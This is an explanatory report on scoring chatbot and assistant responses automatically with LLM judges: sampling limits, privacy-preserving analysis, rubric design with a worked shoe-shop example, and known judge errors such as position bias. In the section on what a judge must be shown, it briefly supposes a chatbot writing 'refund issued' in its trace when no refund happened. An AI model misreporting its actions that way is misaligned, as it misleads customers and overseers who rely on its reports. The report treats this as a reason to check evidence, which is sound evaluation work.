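# Evaluating AI Responses Automatically When There Are Too Many for People to Read

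## Why people cannot review the responses of a large AI product

Automated evaluation of AI responses means scoring the output of a chatbot, an assistant or an AI search engine with software, while people set the standard and check the scores. The software is usually a large language model (LLM), the same kind of system that wrote the response. It receives a response and written criteria, and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. Companies use the verdicts to track a product's quality from day to day, compare one version with the next and find responses that went wrong. They turned to software mainly because there are too many responses for people to read.

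ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The latest count of messages is about 3 billion a day, from Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), an article on a Jordanian news site that relays a New York Post report. This count is second-hand, but it is consistent with the mid-2025 figure of over 2.5 billion a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, in the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. People also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

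Even a far smaller product produces too many responses for people to review. Suppose a product gives a million responses a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reading one day's production traffic (the real requests and responses of a deployed product, as opposed to test cases) would take 16,667 hours, or about 2,083 eight-hour working days, and another million responses would arrive the next day. At the same rate, reading 3 billion responses a day would take 6.25 million full-time reviewers.

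### What a random sample can detect

A company that wanted to know only its product's overall pass rate, the share of responses that meet some criterion, would hardly need automation, because people can estimate that rate from a random sample. If reviewers read n randomly chosen responses and a share p of them passes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 reviews and a pass rate of 90%, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the total number of responses, so 1,000 reviews work as well for a product with a billion responses as for one with a million. At a minute per review, two people can finish them in about a day.

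A random sample of responses can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability f in each response, the chance that n randomly chosen responses include at least one case is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1,000 reviews contain a case | Reviews needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at one minute each |
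|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

If a product gives a million responses a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses reaches about 100 users daily. That is a serious problem if the failure is, for example, a dangerous dose of a medicine, and most daily samples would miss it. Even if reviewers find no failures in 1,000 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would be 3,000 failures a day. An engineer looking for a cause would want perhaps ten cases, since one is seldom enough, and finding ten cases of a one-in-10,000 failure takes around 100,000 reviews.

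Small groups of users are also hard to measure by sampling. A group that accounts for 1% of traffic contributes about ten responses to a sample of 1,000. If nine of the ten pass, the group's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 55% to above 99%. Sampling each group separately solves this, but each group then needs its own 1,000 reviews. For 50 languages, that is 50,000 reviews, or 833 hours of reading at one minute each.

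People also cannot review responses quickly enough. A company that changes its model on Tuesday wants to know by Wednesday whether the product got worse. If reviewers read 1,000 responses a day and about 90% pass, the pass rates on two days have to differ by about 2.6 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. A fall from 90% to 89% would usually go unnoticed, even though it means 10,000 more bad responses a day in a product that gives a million. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, reviewers would have to read roughly 15,000 responses from before the change and another 15,000 from after it.

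### Why a minute per response is too little

All of this arithmetic flatters human review, because it supposes that a minute is enough and that the reviewer is right.

Many responses take much longer to review. Khaberni reports survey figures in which 20% of AI users in the United States say they use it for medical advice, and checking a medical answer carefully requires a clinician, who may have to look things up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as in private life to have ChatGPT complete a task for them, such as editing, coding or analysis. A reviewer who wants to know whether code works has to run it. If the average review took 20 minutes, the modest sample of 1,000 would take 333 hours, or about 42 working days. Some of the material is not text. Multimedia requests made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of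 2026, and more than a tenth in countries such as Brazil and Colombia.

Reviewers also have to be able to read the language a response is written in. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and a company can probably hire reviewers who read them. But it also needs reviewers for Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, which each have at least a million active users and have had the fastest relative growth in their share of users since July 2023. It must then make sure that reviewers in all these languages mean the same thing by "helpful".

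Even two people in one office often mean different things by it. The rate at which reviewers agree, which LinkedIn has measured, sets a practical ceiling on how closely any automated score can match human verdicts. Reading more responses does not fix disagreement or error among reviewers. If reviewers catch every bad response but wrongly fail 5% of the good ones, a product with a true pass rate of 90% will appear to have one of 85.5%, whether they read a thousand responses or a million. That 4.5-point error is more than twice the sampling margin above.

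### Limits on who may read a conversation

Even a company with unlimited reviewers could not simply let them read its users' conversations, because people tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their employers' business. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the conflict between users' privacy and the provider's need to know how its product is doing. It also notes that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material.

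The large studies of chatbot use therefore classify conversations without having people read them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations. According to an article from Harvard, where one of the study's economists works, software stripped identifying details from about 1.1 million conversations, and LLM-based classifiers then sorted the messages into categories. No one on the research team saw what any user had written. OpenAI (2026) now publishes such figures regularly as OpenAI Signals, under the same rule that people do not read private conversations to produce them. Signals reports only on sufficiently large groups and adds calibrated random noise to its statistics, a technique known as differential privacy. It also leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and users who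 have opted out of having their data used for training. If a company applies the same exclusions to quality review, its sample cannot show how well the product serves users under 18.

Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, goes further and lets analysts explore traffic that they cannot read. It works in stages:

1. A model describes each conversation by a few attributes, such as its topic, under instructions to omit private details.
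2. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that come from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster in which private information has survived.

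To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit that began with 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. The privacy protection relies on tests like this audit and has no mathematical guarantee, because guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text summaries. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. A person reading one conversation a minute would need 1,667 hours.

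Clio has two limits as a tool for judging quality. It describes what people ask for but doesn't show whether the answers were good. It also drops clusters below a minimum size, so it can miss rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that the system would drop. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a run of 100,000, so with that threshold Clio would drop the cluster even if it contained all ten.

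So a company that wants to catch such failures has to score responses one at a time, and software has to do nearly all the reading. Staff still have to read some responses to check the software's scores, but they can read only the conversations they are permitted to open, which may not resemble the rest.

### Why counting shared words did not fill the gap

Software for scoring text existed long before LLMs. The best-known metrics are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from automatic summarisation. Both compare a text with a human-written reference answer. BLEU mainly measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

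If the reference for a shop's chatbot is "You can return the shoes within 30 days", the response "You cannot return the shoes within 30 days" shares seven of its eight words with the reference but tells the customer the opposite. "Send them back any time during your first month" is a fair answer but shares no words with the reference. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that metrics that count shared words do not capture whether an answer is complete, relevant, or grounded, meaning supported by the source material given to the model. Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare embeddings and handle paraphrase better. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) still finds them too narrow, because the answer closest in meaning to a reference is not necessarily the one people would prefer.

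In production, users ask new questions that have no reference answers. Someone would have to write one for each request, which takes longer than reviewing the response.

### Judges, rubrics and how to measure them

A language model can score a response without a reference answer by reading the request, the response and a description of what counts as good. A model used this way is called a judge, and the written criteria and grade definitions it applies are called the rubric. Human reviewers can use the same rubric. Biskupski and Kleber count the model and its prompt together as one judge because, in their experiments with 37 models and five types of prompt, the best prompt depended heavily on the model. In this report, "evaluator" means the judge, the criteria, the input and the rule that turns the model's output into a verdict, taken together.

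They concluded that judges are a workable substitute for people in basic checks of quality and security. But one person labelled all 534 of their examples, so the results show only how well the judges agree with that person. Any company that relies on a judge has to measure the judge's performance on its own product, using a few standard quantities.

For example, a person and a judge might each score the same 100 responses from the shop's chatbot on the criterion "states the return policy correctly".

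| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person fails | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The person passes 80% of the responses and the judge passes 82%. If the person's labels are right, the judge passes 76 of the 80 good responses, a **sensitivity** of 95%, and fails 14 of the 20 bad ones, a **specificity** of 70%. The two pass rates are close only because the judge wrongly fails four responses and wrongly passes six, and these errors partly cancel. Of the 18 responses it fails, 14 are bad, a flag precision of 78%. That precision would be much lower if bad responses were rarer.

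The meaning of these names depends on what the judge is meant to detect. Biskupski and Kleber's judges flag undesired content, so a "positive" in their data is a bad response, and sensitivity would be the share of bad responses that the judge flags. Readers who compare figures from different papers should first check what each paper counts as a positive.

Judge and person agree on 90 of the 100 responses. That sounds high, but a judge that passed everything without looking would agree on 80. **Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the person passes 80% and the judge 82%, and their verdicts have nothing to do with each other, they will both pass a response 65.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.82) and both fail it 3.6% of the time (0.20 × 0.18), which makes 69.2% in all. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

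κ = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, despite its 80% agreement.

### Tests before release and scoring of live traffic

Developers use judges in two settings that are easy to confuse. The first is before a release, when they run a model on a fixed set of test requests. They choose the requests and can have experts write reference answers. The human labour is modest because people prepare the test once and developers can repeat it on each new version. If the results are bad, they can hold back the release.

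Developers do not choose the requests in live traffic. There is usually no reference answer, and the mix of requests shifts from week to week. The user has normally read the response before it is scored, so live scoring can limit how long a failure goes on but seldom prevents the first case. Live scoring can also reveal problems the developer did not foresee, whereas tests before release, as Tamkin and colleagues write, "can only test for issues we think to look for".

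The mix of requests can change quickly. The multimedia share of ChatGPT messages has risen steadily in 2026, and OpenAI dates the rise to 7.8% from the release of a new image model in April. A test set from the previous winter would give such requests too little weight. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of its chatbot, Claude. Probably no test set would have contained this case. Each conversation looked unremarkable on its own, and the pattern appeared only across many of them. Anthropic banned the accounts. A developer can also add failures found in live traffic to the tests for the next release.

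## Turning user experience into criteria a machine can apply

The simplest rubric is the single question "Was this a good response?" The answer is of little use because "good" covers accuracy, length, tone, sources and anything else a reader cares about, and the judge has to decide how much each of them counts. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa*, a test of language models on real Brazilian chats, that combining so many dimensions into one number makes scores harder to reproduce, hides the reasons for them and requires a stronger judge. An engineer also can't tell from a low score what to fix.

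People have the same trouble with the question. Dropbox Dash is a tool that searches a company's files and answers questions about them. In its early days, product managers and engineers debated whether its answers were good enough, "each using their own mental scoreboard", according to *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025).

### What a direct question costs

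Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues at Microsoft measured the problem in *LLM-RUBRIC* (2025, first presented at a conference in 2024). They collected conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Five versions of the chatbot each talked to simulated users about 50 topics, producing 250 conversations. Three annotators from a pool of 24 rated each one, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings. Thirteen of the annotators then talked to the chatbots themselves and rated their own 223 conversations.

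Each annotator rated overall satisfaction from 1 to 4 and answered eight finer questions:

1. Could an intelligent human have written the assistant's replies?
2. How many of the user's questions could the reference documents answer?
3. How many of the assistant's claims carried a citation?
4. How many of the citations supported their claims?
5. Were the cited sources the best of those available?
6. Were the replies free of repetition and needless detail?
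7. Were they concise?
8. Did the number of turns suit the problem?

Hashemi and colleagues put the same nine questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one at a time, and recorded the probability it gave to each permitted answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these probabilities how a particular annotator would answer. Each layer has weights that all annotators share and a correction for each individual, because some people rarely give a 4 and others often do. They trained the network on all nine questions first, then focused on overall satisfaction. They used only the artificial conversations for training, so they could use the real ones to test whether the method carries over.

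The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the predicted and the actual rating in which large misses count extra.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction (1–4) | Error, artificial conversations | Error, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating, whatever the conversation | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The model's most probable direct answer | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| The model's direct answer, averaged over its probabilities | 0.86 | 0.90 |
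| The direct answer, adjusted to each annotator | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All nine answers, adjusted to each annotator | 0.40 | 0.42 |

When the researchers asked the model directly, it did worse than a program that always guesses the average. Adjusting the direct answer to each annotator barely helped. Adding the eight finer answers roughly halved the error.

The size of that gain is uncertain. On the real conversations, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings. If the error and the correlation were calculated from the same pool of ratings, a correlation that low would put the error at 0.77 or more, so either Hashemi and colleagues grouped the ratings differently for the two measures or one figure is wrong. The combined rubric does much better on both measures, so its lead is more credible than the reported halving of the error. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current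 judges, and a newer model might answer the direct question better.

Removing the question about whether claims carried citations raised the error on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.57, while removing the one about repetition hardly changed it. Removing the adjustment for individual annotators raised the error most, to 0.60. When the network also received the annotators' own answers to the eight questions, the error fell to 0.29, so the model's poor answers caused much of the remaining error. Its answers on repetition, conciseness and the number of turns barely correlated with the annotators'.

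Asking separate questions also reveals differences that an overall grade hides. The chatbot version without access to documents scored highest for natural replies in the artificial conversations (3.4) but lowest for satisfaction (2.3), so a team that asked only about natural language would have picked the least satisfying version.

### Where the criteria come from

A product's owners usually write the first set of criteria, since they know what the product promises. The judge for Dropbox Dash checks, among other things, whether the answer addresses the query, whether the supplied context supports all its factual claims, and whether it is clear and well formatted. Owners can write such a list in an afternoon, but they are guessing at what users notice and may leave out the failures that annoy users most.

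Specialised subjects need experts to write or correct the criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report that HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. They regard experts as the best source of criteria but too expensive to use routinely. In a cheaper method, which they credit to Shi and colleagues, a model drafts the rubric and experts correct it once. The shared rubric also made the human raters agree more with each other.

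Users' own words are a third source. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe a method called SPUR, which builds a rubric from conversations that users have rated with a thumbs up or down:

1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user's messages express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
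2. It condenses these reasons, a batch of 100 at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. Each new batch includes the list so far, so the rubric can draw on more conversations than fit into one prompt.
3. For a new conversation, it answers yes or no to each of the 20 items and gives every "yes" a weight from 1 to 10. The score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction, and can run from −100 to 100.

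For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the signs of satisfaction included thanks and curious follow-up questions. The signs of dissatisfaction included repeating a request and pointing out an error that the chatbot did not acknowledge. With a rubric learned from about 400 conversations, SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75.4. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and 100 is perfect. GPT-4 without the rubric scored 68.3. A simple regression on embeddings scored 73.3, but it fell far behind SPUR on three smaller sets of conversations with booking and recommendation systems.

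Those three sets also show that satisfaction depends on the product. Rubrics learned from each set did 13% better on average than the one learned from Copilot. For a travel-booking chatbot, GPT-4 found signs that a general list would be unlikely to include, such as a false confirmation message.

SPUR instructs GPT-4 to evaluate the user's messages and to use the chatbot's replies only as context. The score therefore measures whether the user seemed pleased, so a user who warmly thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer counts as satisfied. SPUR also has no class for neutral users, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which compares SPUR with a newer method, had to treat scores near zero as neutral.

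Written complaints can describe the response itself. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) started with about 22,000 medical visits where Abridge's software drafted the clinical note and the clinician left a comment and a star rating. A model turned batches of comments into candidate yes/no questions, such as whether the note gives a timeline for follow-up. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and removed questions that did not apply to every note.

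They also tested whether a judge could tell when a note failed each question. They took ten notes that passed the question and had a model rewrite them so that they should fail. If the judge failed fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes, they dropped the question. An algorithm then chose a set of the remaining questions that covered as many complaints as possible with little overlap.

Zhou and colleagues compared the final checklist of 25 questions with ten questions that a model had written without seeing any feedback. A classifier based on the 25 questions predicted star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the ten. Two limitations weaken this evidence. The classifier worked from the clinicians' comments and never saw the notes, and 25 questions give it more information than ten. In a more direct comparison of 109 pairs of notes, those that experts preferred scored significantly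 higher on the feedback checklist, but not on the other one. The feedback checklist also caught repeated sentences and scrambled text, which the other missed.

However, feedback does not capture failures that users miss. A clinician who does not notice that a note omits an allergy will not complain about it, so the comments will not lead to a question about allergies. A team that draws its criteria from feedback still needs an expert to add criteria for these failures.

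### People revise their criteria as they grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt an assumption behind all these methods, that the standard already exists and only has to be written down. Nine practitioners who had built on language models used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for a model whose task was to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

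Five of the nine participants changed their minds about their criteria while grading, a pattern Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, both decided that most was enough. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another admitted marking an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

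The participants needed criteria to grade with, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this problem, because the participants were adapting their standards to what this particular model produced. If so, people may have to reconsider criteria that seemed settled when they switch to a new model.

A team should therefore read responses before it writes the rubric. One participant who had chosen criteria before looking at responses said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples. The team also has to regrade old examples whenever it changes a definition. Otherwise its calibration set (the responses that both people and the judge have scored) will mix two standards, and some of the judge's apparent errors will appear only because people changed their minds.

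Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested letting models, rather than people, find the vague clauses, using five current judges from three companies. A model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human grades. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards that Han and Kim had set in advance. Even when a rewrite leads every judge to read a clause the same way, people still have to check that this is the intended reading.

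Human involvement also helped in a smaller test by Shankar and colleagues. Four checks based on criteria people chose caught 73% of bad product descriptions, while nine checks written by a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, summaries of medical calls, each set caught only a third of the bad outputs.

### What each design choice gives up

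Once a team has its criteria, it must decide how to score them. Scoring each attribute separately shows what went wrong but can miss a fault in the response as a whole. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2026) in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges giving one overall verdict guided by a detailed rubric did better than judges checking small items. A judge that checks the points in an answer one by one may miss what the answer omits. A rubric can include one overall question about completeness alongside its narrower checks.

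Criteria can go into one prompt or several. People who like one quality of a piece of work tend to rate its other qualities higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect, and researchers have found related effects in language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. This multiplies the number of calls to the judge, so a checklist of 25 questions, asked separately about a million responses a day, needs 25 million calls a day.

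The choice of scale involves a similar trade-off. Pass/fail verdicts are easy to count and act on, and Chen and colleagues report that replacing graded scales with finer yes/no items made raters agree significantly more. But a yes/no item treats minor and severe failures alike, and someone has to decide whether partial success counts as a pass. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), automated judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said that an AI-written research plan violated an item, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts said that the plan satisfied it, probably because the judges accepted partial fulfilment less often. A judge that strict would report a far lower pass rate than the experts, and MagicSchool, an education company, ended up loosening its rubrics.

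Graded scales distinguish minor errors from serious ones, but people use them differently. If one rater gives a 2 ("disagree") and another gives a 4 ("strongly agree"), the average is 3 ("agree"), which neither of them chose. The numbers also need to reflect a real order among the answers. On the question about the number of turns, Hashemi and colleagues coded "too many" as 1, "too few" as 2 and "about right" as 3, which makes too few turns look closer to the ideal than too many.

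Raters often find it easiest to say which of two responses is better, and they tend to agree more on this than on absolute scores, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models. However, comparisons do not produce a pass rate, and the better response may still be bad. They also require a second response, which live traffic normally does not contain. Comparisons are therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of a product than for monitoring one.

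Dropbox uses different scales for different purposes. Citations get a yes/no check, and a missing one blocks a change to the product. Response time has a numerical limit. Tone and narrative quality get graded scores, which the team tracks on a dashboard.

The same criteria can apply to every response, or a model can write new ones for each request. Specific criteria catch more problems. Chen and colleagues cite research on code by Pathak and colleagues, in which rubrics written for the individual question far outperformed generic ones. But if the criteria differ for every response, a fall in the pass rate may only mean that they became harder to meet. The model may also write bad criteria, and Chen and colleagues warn that a judge can perform worse with these than with none. They report that examples in a rubric tend to improve agreement between judges and people, while complexity reduces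 it. One compromise is to apply a few criteria to all responses and add a fixed set for each common type of request.

A rubric can set one standard for all users or different standards for different groups. Suppose 70% of a product's users want short answers and 30% want every step explained. If the rubric follows the majority and the product gives only short answers, every answer will pass on length, but 30% of users will be dissatisfied. Such splits are common. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines several sets of human ratings and finds that, for every criterion, raters agreed only partly or hardly at all on more than a third of the items.

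Separate standards solve this, but they require separate human labels for each group, and the company has to know which group a user belongs to. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, in which the team predicts the verdicts of several trusted raters and chooses how to combine them. The team can average the predicted verdicts to get a general measure of quality. Where a mistake would be serious, it can instead send a response for review if any one of the raters would probably object.

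### What a judge can and cannot see

A judge can apply a criterion only if it is given the evidence that criterion requires. The response alone is enough to assess tone, but assessing completeness also requires the user's request, and assessing grounding requires the documents the model was given. Zhou and colleagues' method allows only questions that a judge can answer from the note and the transcript of the visit.

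Some of what users care about happens after the response and outside the conversation. The text of a support answer does not show whether the advice fixed the router or whether the customer still trusts the company a month later. A later message from the user may contain a hint, and SPUR relies on such hints, but many users leave without writing again. Kulkarni and colleagues list task success and users' confidence in answers among the things Dropbox still hopes to measure.

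A team also cannot assume that a response's visible qualities indicate its invisible ones. Hashemi and colleagues tried FActScore, which estimates the share of factually correct sentences, and found that its correlation with user satisfaction was only about 0.2. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which criteria related to users' trust predicted how many people became customers, but criteria for technical ability did not. Checking facts still matters, since a satisfied user may have believed something false, but a team has to compare its criteria with real outcomes before it calls their average "user experience".

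### A worked rubric for a helpful support answer

Suppose the owners of the online shoe shop from the previous section say that its support answers "should feel helpful". They can follow Commey, who breaks such a wish into testable properties, such as giving steps the customer can act on and matching dates and numbers to the source.

A customer tells a shop's chatbot that the shoes they bought three weeks ago are too small and that they have lost the receipt, and asks whether they can still return them. The judge receives this message, the chatbot's response and the shop's policy. Under the policy, customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery with either a receipt or an order number, and can print a return label from the "Orders" page. The policy does not cover how long refunds take.

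| Criterion | Pass | Fail | Borderline, with ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the customer's actual question | "Yes, if they are unworn. Your order number will do instead of the receipt." | "We want every customer to love their shoes." | "We accept returns within 30 days with a receipt or order number." **Fail:** the customer has to work out that this means yes. |
| Gives a next step the customer can take now | "Go to Orders, select the shoes and print the label." | "Please follow our returns procedure." | "Contact our support team to arrange it." **Fail:** the policy offers a quicker way. It would pass if the policy required a call. |
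| Makes no claim about the shop that the policy does not support | "You have 30 days from delivery." | "You have 60 days from delivery." | "Refunds usually arrive within a week." **Fail:** this may be true, but the policy does not say so. |
| Does not ask for information the customer has already given | "Have you worn them outside?" | "What is wrong with the shoes?" | "When did they arrive?" **Pass:** the customer gave the date of purchase, and the 30 days run from delivery. |

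The borderline column takes the longest to write and is probably the most useful, because two careful people could rule differently on any case in it. The rulings belong in the judge's prompt as examples, and reviewers will add more as they find new cases. LinkedIn similarly collects precedents for its written policy.

The rubric also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The shop could fail any response that contains an unsupported claim, since such a claim may cost the customer money, and report the other three criteria separately. The judge should also be able to answer "not applicable". If the customer just says "thanks", for example, the chatbot has no question to answer and no next step to give.

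Before relying on the rubric, the shop can test it as Zhou and colleagues did, by taking responses that pass, rewriting each one to break a single criterion, and checking whether the judge detects the violation. It should also ask people for their overall impression of a sample of real responses. If they keep describing responses as unhelpful even though those responses pass all four criteria, the rubric is missing a criterion, and the shop should look for it in those responses.

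## How a language model judges a response, and the errors it makes

Once the shoe shop has its rubric, software has to apply it to every response. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a system from Dell Technologies that does this for a technical-support chatbot, which answers questions using retrieved documents.

### One judgment, step by step

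The system scores one response as follows:

1. A program collects the customer's latest message, the earlier conversation, the subject and description of the support case, the documents the chatbot retrieved, and the response.
2. It inserts all this into a fixed prompt that contains the rubric and tells the judge to use no outside knowledge.
3. It sends the prompt to the judge once, with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.
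4. The judge returns eight scores between 0 and 1, each with a brief reason. It writes them in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read.
5. The program checks that the output has the required form. If it doesn't, the program asks again a limited number of times and then sets the case aside for inspection. Otherwise it combines the eight scores into a weighted total, in which support from the documents counts most (20%).

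In the shoe shop, a stored result might consist of the criterion "makes no unsupported claim", the verdict "fail" and the reason "promises a refund within a week, but the policy gives no time". The reason lets an engineer check the verdict in seconds.

The last step causes more trouble than one would expect. Biskupski and Kleber dropped seven of their 37 models early, mostly very small ones, because those models did not reliably produce readable JSON. The 12 models that reached the final round mostly gave usable output about 99% of the time, but when the smaller ones had to reason at length about jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), only 74–85% of their output was usable. A few models invented a verdict, "somewhat similar", that the prompt did not allow, and others refused to judge harmful text. Missing verdicts are therefore concentrated in difficult and harmful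 cases, and a program that silently drops these cases will probably report too high a pass rate.

Ordinary code should check any criterion that has an exact rule, such as whether a response is within the length limit, every required field contains something, a link opens or an order number exists. Code costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, while a judge may miscount the words. Code can also check part of a criterion and leave the rest to the judge. For example, Chhabra and colleagues ask their judge whether the response has corrupted any commands, error codes or file paths. A program could look up each error code in the retrieved documents, and the judge would then decide whether it was the right one for the problem.

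### What the judge must be shown

Suppose the shop's chatbot can issue refunds and tells a customer, "I have refunded your €80." The judge can assess the tone from this sentence, but to check whether the refund happened, it needs the trace, the full record of the chatbot's work, including its tool calls and their results. If the chatbot called the refund tool for the right order and the payment system reported success, the trace supports the claim. If the tool returned an error, or the chatbot never called it, the claim is false. The chatbot's own notes in the trace are not evidence, because it can write "refund issued" whether or not the refund happened.

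The judge also needs the earlier messages to tell whether a reply asks for something the customer has already given. Chhabra and colleagues score every reply together with its history, then average the scores for each conversation. In their comparison of two chatbots, generic measures rated the first as more faithful to the documents and the second as more relevant to the question. The judge that saw the history and case details scored the second chatbot higher on longer queries, at 0.81 to 0.71, but there was no clear difference on short ones.

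A conversation can fail even when its replies score well on average. Five accurate, polite replies may leave the customer's router broken, so a team also needs to judge the whole conversation, for example by whether it solved the problem.

Even a complete trace may lack the decisive fact. For example, the payment system might accept a refund request that the bank rejects an hour later. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that can look for such evidence themselves. An ordinary judge computes a verdict ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the material to judge and C is the context someone supplies. A judge with tools runs a check, adds the result to what it has found so far, and then either runs another check or gives a verdict. It might run code, query a database, or compare a dose with current prescribing information. Some systems follow a fixed list of checks,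 while others choose each check based on the last result.

Giving judges tools has had uneven benefits so far. In a comparison by You et al., five judges with tools did not consistently beat ordinary ones on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test which response people prefer. Outside evidence probably matters less for that than for checking an agent's actions, such as a refund, so the benchmarks may understate how much tools help with such checks.

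The extra cost is easier to estimate. Chhabra and colleagues estimate that one ordinary judgment costs about 1.4 cents, for 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Suppose a judge with tools takes ten steps, rereads everything at each step, and adds 1,000 tokens each time, 400 of which it writes. At the same prices, each judgment would cost about 27 cents, or roughly 20 times as much, though discounts for repeated text would reduce this. For a million responses a day, the daily bill would rise from $14,000 to $270,000. It would make sense for a company to use such judges only for actions with consequences, and to let them read but not change anything. Otherwise, a judge that repeats the agent's steps to see whether they work could issue a second refund.

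### Errors that judges make

**Order.** A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and showed the judges pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first-placed answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 percentage points from half, but Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19 points away.

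The newest models make this error much less often. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave the same tests to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five models from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. These figures exclude the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Scoring one response at a time, as live monitoring usually does, avoids the problem.

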